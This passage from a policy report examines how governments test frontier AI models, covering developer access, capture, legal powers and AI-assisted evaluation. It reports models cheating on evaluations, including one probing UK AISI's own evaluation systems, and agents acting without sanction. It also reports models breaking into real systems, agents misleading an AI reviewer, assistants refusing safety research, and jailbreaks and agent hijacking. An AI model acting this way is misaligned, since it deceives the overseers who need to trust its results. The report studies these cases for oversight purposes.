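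Training details matter because a good test result may mean that the model really behaves well or that the developer trained it on something close to the test. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that it is hard to tell whether companies' training simply taught models to game the benchmarks for alignment. Training records would help testers tell the difference, but British testers apparently don't get them.

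Governments can buy computing more easily, but developers supply some of that too. OpenAI and Anthropic are to give Britain's new AI biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million in model credits, which is twice the laboratory's public funding and three times UK AISI's annual budget. The credits probably cost the companies less than their face value, and the laboratory can spend them only on the two companies' models. The gift isn't a direct conflict of interest, because the laboratory will look for biological threats rather than assess its donors. But a government whose laboratory relies on donated services has a reason to avoid conflict with the donors.

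Finally, developers know how to get the best performance out of their models. A score depends partly on scaffolding, the software and tools around the model. IFP notes that finding the best set-up takes experimentation, which the developer has usually already done.

Governments can get some expertise from testing firms instead of developers. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes a set of 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI built with the American centre. The questions have both harmless and harmful uses, and Scale tested about 30 frontier models on them. The best models got about two-thirds right, and models usually answered even when they had identified a possible harmful use. Scale keeps the questions private so that developers can't train on them. But Scale isn't fully independent of the industry, because Meta bought a 49 percent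 stake in it in June 2025. The government will have to ensure that nobody at Meta can see the questions.

### What the private versions contained

Anthropic writes reports on the risks of its own models and publishes redacted versions. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the section on models that pursue goals their developer didn't intend, using METR's copy of the internal version from August. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low in July, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough rather than because of safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

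After reading examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, the reviewers thought one safeguard, the company's monitoring of its models, was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anyone who saw only the public evidence would have trusted the monitoring too much, and adding more reviewers without access to the withheld examples would not have corrected the mistake.

The reviewers still depended on Anthropic. They worked only from its internal report, and the company could have vetoed publication or redacted any part. It did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

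Anthropic was much less open two weeks later, when METR published its study of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. The company told them it was removing confidential information that could help other developers go faster. That is a serious reason if one fears a race, but the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and outsiders can't tell how much of the redaction serves each purpose.

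*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) gives an example of what a private version can add. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private report put its central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in that report. A minister who read the public statement would have been less worried than one who read the private report, even though the public statement wasn't false.

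Developers can share confidential material with officials without making it public. IFP writes, however, that briefings to American policymakers are infrequent and tend to be "high-level and sanitized". Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would give legislators the evidence without revealing it to competitors, provided they kept it confidential.

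### What a state can compel

Governments can force companies to provide some of what they won't give voluntarily. The EU AI Office has powers to demand information and evaluate models, backed by large fines. Christoph puts the maximum fine for Google's parent company above €9 billion, and the company could be fined more than €3 billion for withholding information. If a developer offers to reduce a risk, the European Commission can make the offer legally binding.

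The United States has acted faster, using a law that Congress wrote for other purposes. The June export controls forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models for 19 days, until 1 July, as Conner describes in *The Many Open Questions*. Because this had just happened to a rival, OpenAI may not have regarded the government's request to limit GPT-5.6 as optional.

Legal orders and money can replace only some of what developers now provide.

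| What evaluators need | Could a legal order obtain it? | Could money? |
|---|---|---|
| Models before release | Yes | No |
| Time | Yes, if the law sets a minimum | No |
| Versions without safeguards | Yes | Partly, by paying people to break the safeguards |
| Training details | Yes, if officials know what to ask for | Hardly |
| Computing | Rarely necessary | Yes |
| Know-how | Only what is written down | Yes, but slowly, through hiring |

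A government without technical staff would struggle to use these powers well. It can order a withdrawal with only a legal basis, but it needs expertise to decide whether a model is dangerous enough to withdraw and when it can safely return. The Brennan Center reported that the June action apparently followed a tip from another company. No public test result explains why the models came back. Officials may have had good secret evidence for both decisions. If not, they relied on one company's word to withdraw the models and perhaps on another's to restore them.

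Governments that demand information also need people who can interpret it. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it found that the company had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one. METR also thought the survey was too small and crude to provide much evidence about the risk from automated research. It agreed that this risk was very low, but only because of other evidence. An official with a legal right to the survey but no experience of such surveys might have accepted the company's summary.

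This work doesn't necessarily take many people. METR's study of Anthropic took about 27.5 person-weeks. Two such studies a year at each of six developers would take 330 person-weeks, or about 7.5 people working 44 weeks a year. The EU's safety unit has about 40 staff, enough for this one task. Finding eight people who could do it as well as METR is harder, and even METR and Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to interpret much of the evidence.

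The EU's experience with online platforms suggests that legal powers can work before anyone pays a fine. Christoph notes that the Commission opened proceedings against X within months of gaining powers over large platforms, then against TikTok, Meta and others. None of the early cases led to a fine in the first year, but platforms took the rules more seriously. The team enforcing those rules was larger than the AI Office's and had years of experience in competition law.

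### How the relationship can break

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began over how the military could use the company's models, not over their safety. Anthropic sought assurances that the military wouldn't use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused to accept any restrictions. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the department exclude a supplier from contracts.

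Courts have disagreed about the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The ruling still stood in mid-November, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

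The appeals court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. An army has reason to worry that a supplier might alter a system the army relies on. But oversight bodies need developers to have this ability, because a developer that couldn't change its model couldn't fix the weaknesses testers report.

The dispute hasn't ended government testing. The American centre's agreement with Anthropic continued under new terms in May. But the National Security Agency, which decides which models the June order covers, is part of the Defense Department, so Anthropic is supposed to volunteer its unreleased models to a branch of the department it is fighting in court.

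If a developer expects officials to punish it in one area for a disagreement in another, it will probably have lawyers check everything it tells them. Testers would then get less information, and get it later, even if the developer never formally refused a request. The California ruling offers some protection against retaliation, though a company may wait months for a court to provide it. Other governments can suffer too, as when the White House interrupted Britain's access for 17 days.

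### Cooperation or capture

Cooperation has produced quick results. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, the American centre found two new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that acts on a user's behalf. Under certain conditions, an attacker could control the agent remotely and impersonate the user, and the testers' attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. Anthropic changed the design of its safeguards after British and American testers broke earlier versions. A formal order would have taken longer, and a company preparing to contest it would have been slower to admit the problem.

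A cooperative company can also offer things that no official would know to demand. Anthropic showed METR forecasts of how a future model would score on internal measures. Officials could legally request those forecasts only if somebody outside the company knew they existed. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a voluntary pilot on the risks from AI agents used inside companies, in which Google, Meta and OpenAI took part alongside Anthropic.

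Even preparing material for outsiders can uncover problems. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems. In August, staff assembling material for METR found transcripts that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

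The argument against relying on cooperation is that it leads to capture, in which an overseer comes to serve the interests of those it oversees. This can happen without anyone acting in bad faith. Suppose a testing body expects to examine 20 more models from a developer and thinks that publishing a harsh finding carries a 5 percent risk of losing access to all of them. The expected loss is one test (20 × 0.05), so a sensible director might soften a minor finding to avoid it. The director would have little reason to soften the finding if the body had a legal right to the models.

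Britain has other reasons to keep developers happy. It signed up Anthropic to help with public services in February 2025, around the time it took "safety" out of UK AISI's name, as Fortune's *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* (2025) reported. That July it signed a partnership with OpenAI covering security research and possible investment in British data centres, according to Cyprus Mail (2025). Peter Kyle, the minister responsible for UK AISI, said the change he wanted "can't be achieved without companies like OpenAI". OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business also support the Alignment Project, through which the institute funds outside research. The same ministry therefore wants both money and candour from these companies. None of this shows that a company has influenced a test result, and the institute has found major gaps in every leading model it tested.

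Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR fails as a check because it isn't independent, has too few staff and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a building that hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest.

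Gyges is right about authority. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that in October Anthropic gave six METR employees equipment and desks in its offices, but can still require redactions. Anthropic agrees in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators need independence and shouldn't own its shares. Anthropic's authority doesn't necessarily make METR's findings lenient. METR criticised Anthropic's evidence in May and got deeper access in October. Five days after Anthropic announced that access, METR published its "far from adequate" verdict, and Anthropic didn't use its veto.

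This is good evidence against the crudest form of capture, but it comes from one company in one year, and METR agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion each time. A harder test would come if an evaluator found a risk unacceptable just before a profitable release. The case for cooperation would be much stronger if the evaluator could publish that finding and still get access to the next model.

Brinsa notes that Anthropic could decline METR's individual requests. Evaluators could provide other evidence sooner by publishing how many requests each developer refuses. A rise in refusals after harsh reports would suggest that developers punish criticism.

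Governments could also have two teams test the same model with the same access and time, one that depends on developers' goodwill and one that doesn't. The federally funded research centres that the Federation of American Scientists proposes as assessors could supply the independent team, since they don't rely on developers' money. If these centres regularly reported more serious weaknesses than the other testers, capture would be a likely explanation, but so would a difference in skill. To help distinguish the two, an auditor with a security clearance could compare the testers' confidential notes with their published reports.

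The EU could test whether compulsion gets more information from developers than voluntary cooperation does. The AI Office has so far preferred dialogue to formal demands, but it could order developers to hand over the same kinds of training records that they already share voluntarily with outside evaluators. If the order produced important material that the evaluators had never seen, voluntary access would have been less complete than it appeared. The case for cooperation would be much stronger if the order led to a year of litigation and produced only what the evaluators already had.

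## AI tools as a multiplier for small teams

A testing body that can't hire quickly can still increase its capacity if each tester gets more done. Testers in Britain and the United States already use AI for much of the routine work in an evaluation, and have published enough about their methods to allow a rough estimate of the gain. The gain is large for a small team but limited, because the tools speed up only some tasks.

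### What AI does in an evaluation

AI can draft test questions in bulk, so choosing which ones to ask is the scarcer skill. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) applied a statistical method from human exams to 192 language models' results on eight safety benchmarks. For several benchmarks, about ten questions were enough if the software picked each one based on the model's earlier answers, which cut the cost by 97 to 99 percent. The method suits tests made of many short questions, but it can't shorten a single task that takes an agent three days.

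Software can run the agents, but people have to watch them. UK AISI reported that in its July incident, the security team noticed the agents' unsanctioned activity three days after it began. In another cyber test, which the institute had accidentally made impossible to solve, the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's own evaluation systems, according to UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*.

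Attacks on safeguards are easy to automate because success is usually easy to recognise. The algorithm that got anthrax instructions out of a chatbot sent far more prompts than four testers could have typed. But people had to write the algorithm, and only someone who knows biology can tell whether the instructions would work.

AI probably saves the most time on reading transcripts. UK AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a systematic analysis of 6,390 test transcripts, and many of the institute's transcripts run to dozens of pages. At 15 minutes each, one person would need 40 weeks to read them all. If an AI tool flags 5 percent, and people read those plus 64 randomly chosen others, the reading takes about two and a half weeks. But even if none of the 64 shows a problem, up to about 280 unflagged transcripts could still contain one the tool missed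 (at 95 percent confidence).

CAISI, the American centre, built a tool of this kind in 2025 to look for cheating on evaluations. *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* explains that staff began with AI reviewers that flagged too much, such as every internet search. Staff then checked the flags by hand and tightened the rules. The reviewers became much more reliable once they had the intended solution to each task. The centre still combines scores from several AI reviewers because each makes occasional mistakes.

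With this tool, the centre found cheating that was not visible in the scores. CAISI reported that in a set of 40 hacking challenges, OpenAI's GPT-5 found the answer online three times and its earlier o3 did so once. In another test, GPT-4o was supposed to disable a server by exploiting a particular software flaw. It flooded the server with random data instead, and the automatic grader counted that as a success. Staff checked every case of successful cheating that the centre reported.

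The two governments have since pooled their methods. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) is a guide by researchers from UK AISI, the American centre CAISI and METR, among others. In its worked example, models did unexpectedly badly at hacking tasks, and the team suspected that the models were refusing some steps. A search for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry" found a few refusals but missed others that used different wording. AI reviewers can catch more of these, though the guide advises people to check their work. Sharing tools also saves effort. *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*, published by CAISI, describes how the centre helped design features of Inspect Scout, an open-source transcript tool that UK AISI built with the company Meridian Labs.

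AI can also prepare much of a report. In *Transect*, Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) describe a UK AISI tool that turns a long agent run into a timeline and links each label to the transcript. They tried it on an agent writing a machine learning paper. The run produced almost 13 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), 89 percent of them from helper agents. The timeline showed a lot of operational work and writing but little sustained effort to generate hypotheses, a pattern that a reviewer could easily miss in the raw text.

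The table gives an assumed split of a testing team's time, since neither institute publishes one.

| Task | Share of time | What AI can do | What people still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing test items | 15% | Draft questions | Choose the danger and check the answers |
| Running agents | 10% | Run and record many attempts | Set limits and watch for escapes |
| Attacking safeguards | 15% | Send and vary thousands of prompts | Devise new kinds of attack |
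| Reading transcripts | 20% | Flag suspicious runs | Confirm the flags and sample the rest |
| Grading answers | 5% | Score answers and spot broken rules | Settle disputed cases |
| Drafting reports | 5% | Build timelines and tables | Decide what the evidence supports |
| Everything else | 30% | Little so far | Set priorities, negotiate access and brief ministers |

### How much a team gains

If a team spends a share p of its time on work that AI speeds up k times, its output is multiplied by

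1/((1 − p) + p/k)

Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. The first six tasks in the table take 70 percent of the team's time, so p is 0.7. If AI makes all of them ten times faster, output rises 2.7-fold (1/0.37). The gain can't exceed about 3.3-fold (1/0.3), however fast the tools become, because the tasks that take the other 30 percent of the team's time don't get any faster.

With a 2.7-fold gain from AI tools, a team of 100 can do as much as 270 people without them, and it can never do the work of more than 333. A team the size of UK AISI's technical staff would then be well above the middle requirement of 150 technical staff but far below the high requirement of 630. The American centre's 10 to 20 evaluators would do the work of 27 to 54. Both bodies already use some of these tools, so their current output includes part of the gain.

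Once the tools are fast, widening the range of tasks they can do helps more than making them faster. Raising the speedup on those tasks (k) from 10 to 100 lifts the overall gain from 2.7 to 3.3, but raising the share of work the tools can do (p) from 0.7 to 0.8, with k at 10, lifts it to 3.6. For a testing body, that might mean automating the paperwork for access agreements before buying a faster transcript reader.

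The tenfold speed-up is optimistic for some tasks. All five models in UK AISI's study of cheating tried to cheat, and The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4. At that rate, people would have to check about 900 flagged transcripts out of 6,390, not 320. If reading became only three times faster, the team's total gain would be 2.4-fold. Checking and repairing the tools also takes time. If it took another 10 percent of the team's original time, a 2.7-fold gain would fall to 2.1-fold.

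A growing requirement also eventually overtakes a one-off gain. If the requirement grows by 50 percent a year and the team doesn't grow, a 2.7-fold gain is enough for about two and a half years.

### Research and judgement

The strongest evidence that AI can do more than routine work comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). In the study, AI agents tried to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small open models, including deception, flattery and giving in to attempts to break safeguards. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each kind for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tried each one for about 30 minutes on a single chip and shared the results. A separate program scored the trained models and rejected any method that significantly harmed their general ability.

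The best methods reduced all ten failures, including on a benchmark that the agents never saw. For comparison, 28 researchers who averaged two and a half years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each devising methods. Their ideas covered seven of the ten failures. The agents beat the best human idea on each of those seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Starting the agents from a researcher's idea didn't improve their results. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the training chip, while the researchers received $150.

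The comparison gave the agents an advantage because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas. Luck also somewhat inflated the agents' result, which was the best of about 150 scored attempts. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent. Most cases involved resubmitting an unchanged method to try for a luckier score, but eight involved misleading the AI reviewer that approved proposals.

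Agents like these could be very useful to a testing body on problems with a clear score, such as finding prompts that break a safeguard, though people would still have to decide which scores are worth improving. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) calls such problems "number-go-up tasks" and suggests delegating them even to AI that people don't fully trust.

AI does much worse at judging which research is worth doing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write proposals for AI safety research. Four experienced researchers scored each set, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark kept 92 pairs of proposals that researchers had scored confidently and at least two points apart on a five-point scale. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the proposal the experts preferred 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated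 77 percent for human researchers and 50 percent for random guessing.

Neither figure is precise. With so few pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about plus or minus ten points, so Fable 5 may have done no better than chance. The human figure often combines scores from two people who each rated only one proposal in a pair. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had rated both, agreement was 83 percent. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that neither side had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

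Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents, but they scored near chance on this test of judgement. Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap with humans, partly because Fable 5 scored 69 percent on 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different research questions. Until they do, people at a testing body should choose which dangers to study, because a well-designed test of the wrong danger wastes the body's limited time with developers' models.

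AI tools are riskiest on tasks that nobody can easily check. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that automated safety research could fail even if no AI sabotages it. Many of its tasks are vague and hard to supervise, so the results could look convincing while containing errors that both people and AI agents miss. In a government, an error like that could lead a briefing to wrongly reassure a minister.

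### Blind spots, secrecy and cost

An AI reviewer may miss faults it shares with the model it is reviewing. MINT Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026) describes an experiment by Fornasiere and colleagues on "activation oracles", AI tools that interpret a model's internal activity. The team trained one oracle from a model fixated on Italian food and another from a model fixated on military submarines. Each oracle often missed its own model's fixation but caught the other's. Twenty models with secret words showed the same pattern.

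Adding AI reviewers helps only if they make different mistakes. If three reviewers each miss 20 percent of problems independently, all three miss only 0.8 percent. If half of each reviewer's misses come from a weakness they all share, all three miss about 10 percent. Mixing reviewers from different developers should help, though models trained on similar text may still share some weaknesses. Pilditch and colleagues warn that agreement between AI reviewers doesn't prove them right, and that careless use could replace unread transcripts with "unverifiable claims".

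Asking the tested model what it did isn't a reliable alternative. In UK AISI's experiments, models that tried to cheat described this as wrong less than half the time, and they often left the attempt out of their written reasoning.

Classified work is harder to automate because the AI tool has to run on a secure network. NIST expects the American centre to develop evaluation methods with the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, so those agencies may be able to reuse its transcript tools. They would still need a capable model inside their own systems. Even in unclassified tests, a developer may object if testers send transcripts of its unreleased model to a rival's servers for review.

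AI assistants may also refuse to help. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested four frontier models as coding assistants in a simulated AI lab and found no confirmed sabotage. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Claude Opus 4.5 frequently refused to engage with safety research. A testing body would need an agreement with the developer to relax such refusals, which gives the developer another way to control the testing.

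Computing costs depend mostly on how long the runs are. The hacking test in the joint guide had 40 challenges, with ten attempts at each and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, or at most a billion tokens in total. At an assumed $5 per million tokens, three AI reviewers could read everything once for at most $15,000, much less than people would cost. But some newer evaluations produce billions of tokens in a single run. Three reviewers would cost $75,000 for a run of five billion tokens, on top of the cost of the run itself. A small centre could afford to repeat such a run only a few times, so it couldn't be sure whether a result was typical.

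### How slowly governments adopt AI

*The AI Adoption Gap* (Vaintrob, 2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, found that the US government was falling behind the private sector in adopting AI. Private job adverts were four times as likely as public ones to be AI-related, and the Defense Department accounted for 70 to 90 percent of federal AI contracts. Between 2023 and 2024, civilian agencies more than doubled the number of AI uses they disclosed, but from a low base. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that adoption had sped up, but that a few large agencies still accounted for most of it.

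A budget increase would leave many of the causes in place. Vaintrob points to old computer systems, slow purchasing, scattered data, legal requirements and a shortage of technical staff. Officials also have little to gain from trying a new tool and may be blamed if it fails.

A government whose AI tools are always six months old can still fall further behind. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, its tools handle tasks about a third as long as the newest ones do. When the newest tools can manage three hours of work, the government's can manage about one. A year later, the newest can manage 24 hours and the government's about eight and a half, so there are many more kinds of work that only the newest tools can do.

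UK AISI and the American centre are partial exceptions, since their own engineers build and use these tools. But their findings go to officials who may not have the tools. Suppose testing takes 15 days and deciding how to respond takes another 15. Making the testers 2.7 times faster cuts the total from 30 days to about 21. Ministries could shorten the decision stage by giving the officials who read test reports the same transcript tools, so they can check disputed claims themselves.

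Vaintrob expects that a government that adopts AI slowly now may adopt it hastily in a crisis, with less time for security and testing. A testing body, for example, could start relying on an AI reviewer before anyone has measured what it misses. Vaintrob proposes preparing teams of AI experts that agencies could borrow.

### Whether checking is cheaper than building

AI developers get the same tools before governments do and can run far more copies of them. If AI speeds up developers' research more than it speeds up government testing, governments fall further behind even as every tester becomes more productive. This is a serious objection, and the fact that checking takes little effort only partly answers it.

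Checking an AI model can take few resources. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an outside team that got access to OpenAI's model on 26 October and delivered preliminary findings four days later. An early version with some safeguards turned off rarely refused requests in a test about evading biological screening. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request. SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the public release. Versions with full safeguards had refused throughout, so the weakness was in one layer of protection, but the team found it within days and without having to build a model.

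However, the gap can still grow even if the starting cost is low. Suppose AI makes developers four times as productive and testers 2.7 times as productive. If the checking required grows in proportion to developers' output, the government needs about 1.5 times as many testers as before (4/2.7), however few it started with.

The amount of testing probably won't rise that fast. A new model needs one main set of tests whether a hundred engineers built it or a million AI agents did. If developers use their extra speed to make each model better rather than to release models more often, testers will have to run harder tests but not many more of them. The objection is much stronger if faster research also brings more releases, or if testers have to follow what thousands of agents are doing inside a company.

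How much AI helps also depends on what testers are trying to establish. AI can look for a weakness by making thousands of attempts. Showing that a model won't escape its developer's control is far harder, and more capable models may hide their cheating better. UK AISI says that checking for cheating already slows its results and that cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. In this area, checking may require more resources even as building gets easier.

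Governments can reduce the work of checking safety claims by requiring developers to submit their own test records in a common format, with each claim linked to the test runs it is based on. The developers' AI could do most of the preparation, and government testers could check the claims against the records and run tests the developers hadn't seen.
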